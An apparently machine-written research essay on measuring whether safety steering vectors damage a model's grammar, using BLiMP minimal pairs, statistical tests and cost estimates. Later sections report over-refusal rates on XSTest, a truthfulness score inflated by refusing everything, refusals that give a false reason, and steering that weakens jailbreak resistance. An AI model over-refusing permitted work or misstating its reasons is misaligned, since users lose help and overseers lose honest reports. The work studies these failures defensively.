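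One control of each kind isn't enough. If a safety vector were no different from 19 controls, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage, so it takes at least 19 to reach the usual 5% threshold on a single measure. With one control, the chance is 1 in 2. Testing all 67 BLiMP paradigms separately makes a false positive more likely, so it requires either more controls or a single measure chosen in advance. The shelf vector had opposite effects in its two directions, so unrelated vectors should be tested with both signs. The two signs of one vector still count as one control.

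The test also needs an edit that should damage grammar, such as the Broca's aphasia vector. If neither that vector nor the safety vector lowers the margins, the test may not be sensitive enough to detect damage.

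## How should a grammar test of a steering vector be designed?

Engineers who compress language models face much the same problem as researchers who steer them. They alter a working model, usually by storing its weights with less precision, and then have to show that it still works. Their statistical methods carry over to minimal pairs. Combined with control vectors, they suggest the following procedure, which is an untested proposal:

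1. Choose pairs whose two sentences have the same number of tokens.
2. Before steering, decide which measure and which strength will settle the result, and how large a change is acceptable.
3. Score every pair twice on the unsteered model, to see how much the scores vary by themselves.
4. Score the same pairs with the safety vector at several strengths, including the one intended for use.
5. Score them again with unrelated control vectors of the same length, and with a vector that should damage grammar.
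6. Report damage, no damage beyond the acceptable limit, or an inconclusive result.

### Choosing the pairs

Warstadt and colleagues didn't match the sentences in each pair by token count, so researchers have to do this with the tokenizer of the model they are testing. Leaving out pairs with unequal token counts may remove many pairs from some paradigms, for example if the tokenizer splits most singular verbs in two. Researchers should report how many pairs remain in each paradigm.

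Other filters are less useful. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend removing test items whose result is unlikely to change. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 12,032 exam questions ten times with some randomness, and 5,604 of the questions never changed between right and wrong. The remaining questions included 86% of the answers that changed when the researchers tested a 4-bit version of the model. Removing the stable questions saves computation in an accuracy test, but a similar filter would discard information in a grammar test, because steering can lower the margin of an easy pair without reversing the model's preference.

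Keeping only the pairs that the unsteered model gets right would be worse. Accuracy would start at 100%, so steering could only lower it, and even harmless random changes would look like damage.

For 40 of the 67 paradigms, Li and Kim had annotations marking the word where one sentence in each pair becomes ungrammatical. In these paradigms, a researcher can separate this word's contribution to the margin shift from that of the words after it.

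Rounding can also affect the results. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that logits in a common 16-bit format are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. The two leading tokens tied exactly at up to 6.2% of positions, and these ties accounted for most of the changed predictions under the smallest perturbations. Felicio therefore recomputed the output step in 32-bit precision. A grammar test should do the same, because an average margin shift of 0.05 is smaller than the spacing between 16-bit logits.

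Scoring the unsteered model twice shows how much numerical noise remains. When Kübler and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 25,282 questions twice, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. With different software or hardware, up to 2.8% changed. Scores for fixed sentences should vary less, because the model isn't generating an answer that a tiny rounding difference could change.

### Applying the edit as in use

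The test should use the same layers and token positions as the real intervention. Ong and colleagues add their vectors at every token of the prompt and the response, which is easy to reproduce on a bare sentence. Other methods edit only the response, or a single token at the end of the prompt. A bare sentence has no prompt or response, so it isn't clear where to apply these edits.

The pairs should therefore also appear in the chat format, as the model's reply to a neutral request such as "Write a sentence." Both sentences in a pair follow the same request, so any difference in their probabilities still comes from the sentences themselves. Bare sentences remain useful because most published BLiMP scores come from them. If a method edits only some tokens, the researcher also has to record how many it edited in the test sentences.

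For models that reason before they answer, the test designer must also decide whether to turn reasoning on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved no differently from one trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Scoring a sentence directly after the request is equivalent to testing with reasoning off. If Kaplan's result carries over to steering, this setting is more sensitive, but it may exaggerate the damage users would see with reasoning on.

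Testing the vector at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its intended strength is probably enough. The score at the intended strength is the test's result, and the other scores show how close that strength is to the point where grammar starts to fail.

### Three measures for each pair

Let g be the grammatical sentence and u the ungrammatical one. Write P₀ for probabilities without steering and P₁ for probabilities with it. The changes in log-probability are

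Δg = log P₁(g) − log P₀(g)

Δu = log P₁(u) − log P₀(u)

and the test uses three measures:

- The margin shift, Δg − Δu, is negative if steering weakens the preference for the grammatical sentence.
- A flip is a pair for which the model's preference reverses. Lost and gained pairs need separate counts.
- Δg shows whether the grammatical sentence itself has become less probable.

The next table shows the effect of three invented edits on "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and its ungrammatical partner. Before any edit, the sentences have log-probabilities of −29.3 and −33.5, a margin of 4.2.

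| Edit | Δg | Δu | Margin shift | New margin | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both sentences less probable | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 4.2 | No |
| Weakens the contrast | −0.2 | +1.8 | −2.0 | 2.2 | No |
| Reverses the preference | −2.6 | +2.0 | −4.6 | −0.4 | Yes |

The edit in the top row makes each sentence about 20 times less probable, but the margin doesn't change and the pair doesn't flip. A researcher who didn't measure Δg would conclude that the edit had done nothing. Hardy and Padó recorded the two changes separately for a similar reason, and their results for island sentences were much like the top row.

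A negative Δg can be an intended effect of steering, since a vector for formal writing ought to make casual sentences less probable. But if Δg falls much further than it does with control vectors of the same length, the edit is disturbing the model in a way that the margin doesn't measure.

The test should count sentence pairs that flip from wrong to right separately from those that flip from right to wrong, because gains and losses cancel out in overall accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes this point about compressed models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that two 4-bit versions of Qwen 2.5 7B scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong.

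The number of flips depends on how many margins lie near zero, as Felicio shows for next-token predictions. Similar reasoning gives two approximations for minimal pairs, provided that the shifts are small and unrelated to the original margins. Let ρ be the density of margins at zero, so that a share ρ of the pairs has margins between −0.5 and 0.5 if the density is even there. Then

share lost − share gained ≈ ρ × (average fall in margin)

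share lost + share gained ≈ ρ × (average size of the shift, ignoring its sign)

Suppose ρ is 0.05, steering lowers the margin by 0.4 on average, and the average absolute change in margin is 0.8. Then the net loss is 2% of pairs and 4% flip in total, so 3% are lost and 1% are gained.

### Testing for a change

In a paradigm with 1,000 pairs, these shares mean 30 lost and 10 gained. If the unsteered model got 900 right, the full results are:

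| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right before steering | 870 | 30 |
| Wrong before steering | 10 | 90 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. A common but mistaken test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 pairs. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/1,000) = 0.014

so z, the fall divided by its standard error, is 0.02/0.014, or about 1.43. A difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and most researchers would report no significant change.

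But both scores come from the same pairs, and 960 of those didn't change. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that did. If steering had no overall effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, so with b losses and c gains

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (30 − 10)/√40 = 3.16

A result this extreme would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. With an exact version of this test, Kübler and colleagues could detect a fall of just 0.3 points across a large set of benchmarks. They test only for losses because they want to know whether compression has made a model worse. A steering test should check for gains as well as losses, since an unexpected gain is also a side effect.

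The same net loss is harder to detect when more pairs flip. With 150 pairs lost and 130 gained, accuracy also falls by 2 points, but z is only 1.20.

The margin shift should be the main measure because the margins contain far more information than the flips. In the example, the average margin shift is −0.4. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.9 across pairs, the standard error of their average is 0.9/√1,000, or 0.028, and z is about 14. The flips are still worth reporting because they are easier to interpret.

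*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from a much larger set that someone could have written. A standard error is therefore meaningful even when the model gives each sentence a fixed probability, because other pairs might have given a different result. Working from probabilities does remove the noise from randomly sampled answers, which is an advantage over tests that generate text.

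### Testing 67 paradigms

If steering had no effect and a researcher tested every paradigm at the 5% level, about three of the 67 would look damaged by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97%.

Holm's method keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/67 (about 0.00075), the next with 0.05/66 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The worked example has a z of 3.16, but its p-value of about 0.002 would fail even if it were the smallest of the 67 paradigms. The margin shift in the same example would easily pass.

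The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the paradigms it flags, so it suits choosing which paradigms to examine next. Holm's method is better when a single damaged paradigm would be enough to reject the vector. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

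Four strengths and two formats would turn 67 tests into 536. Naming the main strength and format in advance keeps the number down.

Researchers may also want a single answer for the whole suite. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to get one:

- The pooled test adds up losses and gains across all tasks. It works best when damage is widespread.
- The max drop test uses only the task with the most significant loss, and simulates how large that loss would be by chance. It works best when the damage affects one task.
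- Fisher's method combines the p-values, and its sensitivity falls between the other two.

The max drop test is worth including because a steering vector could plausibly disrupt one grammatical rule and leave the rest alone. However, its simulation assigns each flip by an independent coin toss, which is unrealistic for pairs that share a template. Instead of simulating flips, researchers can use control vectors and check whether the safety vector's largest drop in any paradigm exceeds the largest drop for every control vector. The control vectors are tested on the same templates, so this comparison accounts for what the pairs have in common.

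### Pairs that share a template

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that BLiMP's templates often have little structural variety. A paradigm's 1,000 pairs therefore aren't 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about a grammatical rule.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If dᵢ is the margin shift for pair i, d̄ is the average and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is

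SE = (1/n) √( Σ over groups of [Σ within the group of (dᵢ − d̄)]² )

The formula for the clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction build up and those in opposite directions cancel. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

Within a paradigm, a researcher can group pairs by their critical word, so that 40 pairs with "disgust" don't count as 40 separate verbs. Grouping can't correct for the template, because every pair in the paradigm shares it. A significant result therefore applies only to sentences built from that template, and a claim about the rule in general needs other paradigms or sentences from another source.

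For an average over the whole suite, each paradigm should count as one observation. If the paradigms' average margin shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the suite's average is 0.2/√67, or 0.024. Treating all 67,000 pairs as independent would give 0.0035 and make trivial differences look certain. Even 0.024 is somewhat too low, since several paradigms test versions of the same rule. Kaplan similarly treats each question as one unit, even though the model answers six paraphrases of it.

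### What it takes to claim no damage

A test that finds no significant change may be too small to detect one. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Steering studies often have the same problem. For example, Goyal and Daumé's tests on 500 questions could not distinguish a 7-point fall in accuracy from chance.

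Equivalence testing starts from a bound m, the largest change the researcher is willing to ignore. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of m or more and one to rule out a rise of m or more. This amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the change and checking that all of it lies between −m and m.

These invented results use a bound of 2 percentage points of accuracy, with approximate intervals:

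| Pairs | Lost / gained | Change | 90% interval | Change detected? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 / 10 | −2.0 | −3.0 to −1.0 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 12 / 10 | −0.2 | −1.0 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 1 / 1 | 0.0 | −2.3 to +2.3 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 9 / 0 | −0.9 | −1.4 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

A test with 100 pairs can't rule out a 2-point loss in accuracy, even when accuracy on those pairs doesn't change. Similarly, with about 50 vectors per model, Ong and colleagues couldn't show that the correlation between refusal and similarity to the refusal direction was within 0.2 of zero.

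In the bottom row, steering has a real effect that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports a similar pattern between languages. Four models had statistically significant differences between their English and Korean scores, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the benchmark's 10-point bound for equivalence.

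A researcher has to set the bound before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls limits found this way exclusion bounds. They rule out larger effects but don't show that effects within the bound are acceptable.

No research has established how large a margin shift must be to matter to people who use a model. A researcher can choose a bound by taking a vector that should damage grammar and finding the lowest strength at which readers notice errors in the model's writing. The researcher then measures the average margin shift at that strength on a separate set of pairs and sets the bound at half that shift. The fraction is arbitrary, but it is explicit, so anyone who disagrees can use another.

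Hardy and Padó set a limit in advance of 0.05 on changes to the grammatical sentences' log-probability. They also required no significant difference from random features, using a significance threshold of 0.00025 to allow for many tests. Such a strict threshold guards against false claims of damage, but it also makes "no significant difference" easier to achieve, so meeting that requirement is weak evidence of stability. An interval entirely within ±0.05 would have been better evidence.

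The bound determines how many pairs the test needs. If the true change is zero and s is the standard deviation of the change across pairs, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) s/m)²

Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282 in this formula. The smaller number would be right if the estimate could miss in only one direction, but the estimate can miss in both, so Singh's sample sizes give a chance of about 60%.

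If the margin shifts have a standard deviation of 0.9, a bound of 0.1 requires about 690 pairs. For accuracy, the standard deviation s is roughly the square root of the share of pairs that flip. If 4% flip, a bound of 2 points requires about 860 pairs, and a bound of 1 point requires about 3,400, which is more than any BLiMP paradigm contains.

Claiming that all 67 paradigms are intact is even harder. If each has an independent 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is less than one in a million, even if steering changed nothing. An 80% chance that all 67 pass would require about 1,700 pairs per paradigm with a bound of 0.1, or about 750 with a bound of 0.15. A researcher who wants to make this claim therefore has to accept a wider bound or generate more pairs from BLiMP's templates.

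*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends that when a test finds no effect, researchers report the smallest effect it could have detected. For an 80% chance of detection, this is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.08 for the average margin in the worked example. The paper also recommends saving the result for every pair so other researchers can apply their own bounds without rerunning the model.

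### A vector that should fail the test

The damaging vector shows whether the test can detect damage at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan's earlier study of methods that make models cheaper to run, includes a similar check. It retested two methods that had lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 rating points in previous runs, and registered those figures as predictions. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the predicted sizes were off by about a factor of two.

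The Broca's aphasia vector is the best candidate for this role in a grammar test. The researcher should apply it at several strengths, starting well below the strength at which its effects are obvious. If the margins fall only after the text has visibly broken down, the test is no more sensitive than reading the output.

Another candidate is Li and Kim's grammaticality direction, recomputed at the layer where the safety vector acts. They used it only to classify sentences, so subtracting it may not lower the margins. It should be computed from sentences outside BLiMP, since otherwise the vector and the test meant to detect it would use the same material.

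Neither vector is likely to affect every paradigm. If the Broca vector lowers the margins for agreement but not for islands, that result shows that the test can detect damage to agreement, but not whether it can detect damage in the island paradigms.

### What the test costs

BLiMP has 134,000 sentences. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), they average just under 10 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, so testing one vector at one strength in one format takes about 1.3 million tokens. The chat format adds a short request, but the model can process it once and reuse the result. The test requires no text generation and no judge.

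A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so the full suite takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A data-centre graphics processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish it in about two minutes.

It would be unfair to set BLiMP's 134,000 sentences against the 128,000 or so responses that Ong and colleagues generated per model, because those responses cover all 67 of their vectors. Each vector accounts for 1,920 responses, or 384 at each of its five strengths. The comparison for one vector at one strength is:

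| | Full grammar suite | 100 pairs per paradigm | Cross-effect matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 134,000 sentences | 13,400 sentences | 384 responses |
| Length of each text | About 10 tokens | About 10 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens |
| Scores from a judge model | None | None | 25,728 |

For each of their six sets of prompts, Ong and colleagues report 12 to 17 hours of generation on one graphics processor and about 18 hours of judging. The total is 180 to 210 hours per model, or about three hours per vector for all five strengths. Five passes through the grammar suite, one for each strength, would take about ten minutes. However, the suite measures only grammar, while the matrix measures 67 behaviours, including several that bear directly on safety.

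Controls reduce this advantage. Testing the first safety vector could involve two unsteered passes, four strengths of the vector, 19 control vectors with both signs each, and three strengths of a damaging vector. That makes 47 passes, or 94 with both formats, which would take nearly three hours. That is about as long as one row of the cross-effect matrix takes, although Ong and colleagues ran only a small check with random vectors. Other safety vectors that use the same layer and the same size of edit can share the controls, so each needs only eight more passes, or about 15 minutes.

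Using 100 pairs per paradigm cuts the computation to a tenth but makes each paradigm's standard error about 3.2 times as large. The worked example would have 3 pairs lost and 1 gained, and z would fall from 3.16 to 1. The average margin shift of −0.4 would still be clear, with a z of about 4.4, but its 90% interval would extend 0.15 in each direction, too wide to show equivalence within 0.1.

The average over the whole suite loses much less precision. Its standard error would rise only from 0.024 to about 0.027, because most of its uncertainty comes from differences between paradigms. A smaller sample should therefore keep all 67 paradigms and take fewer pairs from each. This sample is enough to compare many candidate vectors and discard the worst, but the full suite is needed to claim that the chosen vector leaves particular grammatical rules intact.

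## What would a clean or a damaged grammar score say about safety?

A grammar suite matters for safety mainly because its score might warn of damage elsewhere in the model. The argument for using one this way has four steps:

1. A model relies on grammar in nearly all the text it writes.
2. An edit that disturbs the model broadly should therefore disturb its grammar.
3. Preference margins register small disturbances before they cause visible errors.
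4. A grammar suite is therefore a cheap early warning of a harmful steering vector.

### How well the argument holds up

Models use some grammatical rules far more than others. Most sentences have a verb that agrees with its subject, but few contain "ever" or a question word far from its gap. A rule may also depend on a small part of the model. In Kumon and Yanaka's experiment, three of 128 attention heads stood out for linking question words to gaps, so an edit could do a lot of harm elsewhere without affecting them. Damage to those heads could matter beyond grammar, because amplifying them also improved results on HANS. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and many models fail it because they rely on shared words instead of sentence structure.

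The evidence that broad disturbances affect grammar is mixed. Replacing LayerNorm made Verma's models worse at completing stories at every size, but barely changed the largest models' BLiMP accuracy. Verma attributes the losses on both tests to activations that vary in fewer independent directions, which would be a broad disturbance. If so, broad damage can affect grammar and still be hard to detect, at least by measuring accuracy on agreement.

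Hardy and Padó's results give better support to the claim about margins. However, their edits targeted grammar, and margins don't measure changes that affect both sentences in a pair equally.

A different test provides some evidence that checks needing little compute can give early warning of safety side effects. Siu and colleagues normally discard steering settings that cause too much KL divergence on ordinary instructions. When they left out this filter, side effects often more than doubled, so a check that uses no harmful requests can still reduce side effects on safety. Part of the benefit probably comes from weaker steering, since the filter also made steering somewhat less effective. The filter needs only one next-token prediction per prompt, so a grammar suite would be worth the extra computation only if it caught harmful vectors that the filter misses.

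### Harm that leaves grammar intact

The main objection is that steering can do serious harm without disrupting the model broadly. Some of Li and colleagues' vectors sharply raised compliance with harmful requests, yet in 99.8% of their result files, fewer than 5% of the responses were incomprehensible. They also tested general ability using MMLU, with three of their vectors each added and subtracted. Accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points in four of the six models. It fell by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and rose by up to 12.3 points in Qwen 2.5 7B.

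Their results on TriviaQA look even more stable but are hard to trust. Each of the four Qwen models scored the same, to a tenth of a point, under all six settings, which would be surprising if steering was active during the test. Li and Kasneci built a self-awareness vector in the same way, and subtracting it in the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model clearly lowered TriviaQA accuracy.

Goyal and Daumé also found weaker resistance to jailbreaks in models whose general abilities were mostly intact, so the objection doesn't depend on those scores. This makes sense if refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of a reply. An edit that makes the model more likely to comply at that point can leave the rest of its language unchanged. Writing clear instructions for a crime also requires good grammar.

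Steering for honesty can also go wrong in grammatical text. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a truthfulness test whose judge counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect truth score. An established steering method raised Llama 2 7B's truth score but also raised refusals to 31% of answers. A separate informativeness score revealed the problem, but a grammar suite probably would not have.

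A test can still be useful for rejecting bad vectors even if it can't approve good ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes its own safety test as having "negative predictive power", meaning that failure demonstrates a particular weakness but success doesn't establish a general strength. Similarly, a clean grammar score rules out only one kind of damage. But a bad grammar score is a reason to reject a vector on safety grounds only if vectors that damage grammar are more likely than others to damage safety.

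### Harmless changes that look like damage

A steering vector can also shift margins without harming anyone. BLiMP's labels follow standard English, but many people casually say "There's two cats outside", and in some dialects "He don't know" is normal. A vector for informal writing could lower the agreement margins by making such forms more probable. Terse notes often leave out articles and subjects, as in "Will fix tomorrow", so a vector for minimal answers, one of the behaviours Ong and colleagues steered, could also shift margins. A vector that made a model answer in Spanish would lower the probability of every English sentence and might shrink the margins.

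Steering can change how a model interprets sentences without any obvious harm. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) deals with words like "some", which people often take to mean "some but not all". Steering at a fixed strength pushed all four models towards such readings. It also largely erased the differences between expressions, so a model's original preferences no longer predicted which ones it would most readily read this way. The researchers intended the shift towards these readings, so it isn't a side effect, but it shows that a large change in language use can have little to do with safety.

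The pattern across paradigms can help distinguish a change of style from damage. Informal writing might affect agreement, but no common style of English allows "Which is John fixing bikes?", so a change of style should affect the margins for islands less. Researchers could also test a control vector for casual writing. If it shifts the same paradigms by similar amounts, style is a likely explanation.

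### A hundred hypothetical vectors

A grammar suite's usefulness as a safety alarm depends on how often grammar damage and safety damage occur together, which nobody has measured. Suppose a team has 100 steering vectors, 20 of which damage safety, and the suite flags 20. A true alarm is a flagged vector that damages safety, a false alarm is a flagged vector that doesn't, and a miss is an unflagged vector that damages safety.

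| Grammar and safety damage occur together | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Harmful share of flagged vectors | Harmful share of passed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | 16 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 5% |
| Sometimes | 8 | 12 | 12 | 40% | 15% |
| Only by chance | 4 | 16 | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| Less often than by chance | 1 | 19 | 19 | 5% | 24% |

If damage to grammar and damage to safety coincide only by chance, a vector flagged for damaging grammar is no more likely to be harmful than any other. If they coincide less often than chance, a vector with a clean score is slightly more likely to be harmful than average. This could happen because a badly broken model is less useful to an attacker, as with the SSV vector that Goyal and Daumé tested on Qwen.

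When a damaged grammar score is a false alarm about safety, a team may still want to reject the vector because it makes the model write badly.

Screening can save time even when it provides no information about safety. By the earlier estimates, running the grammar suite on all 100 vectors, including controls, would take about 28 hours if the vectors share a layer and edit size. A broader behavioural test takes about three hours per vector, so skipping it for the 20 flagged vectors saves about 60 hours, or 32 after subtracting the screening time. This saving is the same in every row of the table. But if the two kinds of damage are unrelated, the team could save the full 60 hours by discarding 20 vectors at random, and would still lose 16 harmless ones on average.

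To find out which row is realistic, researchers would have to run grammar and safety tests on the same vectors. They should compare vectors at similar strengths, because strong steering tends to damage many abilities at once and could make the two kinds of damage look more closely related than they are. Even 100 vectors would give only a rough answer. If 20 of them were harmful and the suite flagged 16 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 58% to 92%.

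### A warning from syntax probes

Even two measures of grammatical knowledge may not predict each other. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of 32 open models to recover the links between words, such as the link from a verb to its subject. Models with more accurate probes did not reliably do better on BLiMP.

None of the three kinds of syntax probe significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy, and the best one explained only about 5% of the variation between models. Among the individual phenomena, only anaphor agreement was significantly related to probe accuracy, and that may be a coincidence. A control probe, trained to recover similarities between words regardless of sentence structure, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms.

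Agarwal and colleagues also looked at four difficult paradigms where one link seems crucial, such as the link between a verb and a distant subject. For most models, in three of the four paradigms, whether the model found the link matched whether it chose the right sentence in only about 40% to 60% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

With only 32 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Its best overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57. It also compared different models, whereas a steering test compares one model before and after an edit. Even so, if it is this uncertain how well a measure of syntax predicts grammatical choices, we shouldn't assume that grammatical choices predict refusal or honesty well.

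Some shortcuts work within limits. In five of Li and colleagues' six models, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how steering affected one kind of jailbreak. In the smallest model, it explained 2%. The study used only nine vectors per model, and Ong and colleagues found no such relationship for refusal of borderline requests. Still, the cosine takes little computation once the refusal direction is known, and it has more direct evidence behind it than a grammar score does.

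### Pairs that differ in a safety-relevant way

Another approach is to use minimal pairs that differ in safety rather than grammar. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. For example, a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process is paired with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. A good model should answer the first and refuse the second.

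Testing both halves matters, as the rates of full refusal show:

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without a system prompt | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt looks best on the unsafe prompts alone, and Mistral without a safety prompt looks best on the safe prompts alone.

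Prompts close to the boundary can also reveal changes that don't show up on ordinary requests. When Li and Kasneci added a corrigibility vector to Llama 3.1 8B, false refusals fell by 5.6 points on XSTest but didn't change on ordinary instructions. Subtracting the vector raised false refusals by 6.1 points on XSTest and 2.0 on ordinary instructions.

Newer tests keep a request's subject fixed and vary its purpose. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request to explain an event or institution with a request for persuasive content about it. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. It counts a set as safe only if the model responds safely to all three versions.

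Scoring whole sets can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose two models each respond unsafely to three of 30 prompts, which are grouped into ten sets. Both have an average safety of 90%, but if one model's failures are all in a single set and the other's are spread over three, the first is safe on 90% of sets and the second on only 70%. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on every prompt in more of the sets.

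Matched prompts can also show changes in the reason for a refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to danger. Adding a vector specific to one kind of refusal made the model give that kind of reason more often. A test that only counts refusals would miss this change, which matters because a refusal that cites missing knowledge when the real reason is danger is dishonest.

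### What safety pairs lose in control and cost

A researcher could score pairs about social bias the same way as BLiMP pairs, for example by comparing the probabilities of "The nurse said she was late" and "The nurse said he was late". But both sentences are grammatical and they mean different things, so the probability of the message doesn't cancel out as it does for grammatical pairs in Hu and colleagues' theory. A vector that made the model write about women more often would shift the margin between the two sentences even if it didn't change the model's assumptions about nurses. Subtracting the margin between "The person said she was late" and "The person said he was late" would remove some of that effect.

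The right margin is also less clear. The goal could be equal probabilities, or probabilities that match the proportion of nurses who are women. Improving one measure of bias can worsen another. Siu and colleagues found that steering Qwen to give fewer stereotyped answers could make it agree with toxic statements more often.

For refusals, the difference within a pair can hide the very harm that the test should detect. In this invented example, the gap is the log-odds of refusing the unsafe prompt minus the log-odds of refusing the safe one:

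| Model | Safe prompt refused | Unsafe prompt refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5% | 95% | 6 |
| Steered, more compliant with everything | 1% | 73% | 6 |
| Steered, worse at telling the prompts apart | 12% | 88% | 4 |

The vector that makes the model more compliant weakens refusal of the unsafe prompt more, but it leaves the gap unchanged. Canceling a change shared by both sentences makes sense in a grammar test, but in a refusal test a change shared by both prompts may be the harm, so researchers need to report the two rates separately.

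Safety pairs usually take more work to write and score. A program generated BLiMP's 67,000 pairs from templates. Two language models wrote and checked Uppaal and colleagues' 805 prompts, and four people validated the result. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the responses and was among the models tested, which could bias the comparison.

Röttger and colleagues had two people label each response, and they agreed in 94% to 98% of cases. Automatic methods were cheaper but less accurate. A search for standard refusal phrases misclassified a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster because the answer began with "I'm sorry to hear". GPT-4 classified 85% of Llama 2's responses to unsafe prompts as full refusals, while the human annotators classified 99.5% that way.

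Li and Kasneci use a cheaper measure during training. With p and q for the next-token probabilities of the unsteered and steered models, they calculate

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum covers only tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot". They average D over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's response. A positive value usually means that steering has made refusal less likely. The calculation doesn't need a judge, so it could make safety pairs almost as cheap to score as grammatical ones. It would be less reliable for models that refuse at first and then answer anyway, which Llama 2 with its original system prompt did on many of XSTest's safe prompts.

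Plainly worded pairs can still miss serious damage. At full strength, Li and Kasneci's original vectors raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B by only 0.6 points on average, but by 24.1 points when the requests included one simple kind of jailbreak. Researchers could add the same jailbreak text to both prompts in a pair, so that they still differ only in whether the request is harmful. The safe prompt would then show whether the model is refusing the harmful request or reacting to the jailbreak text.
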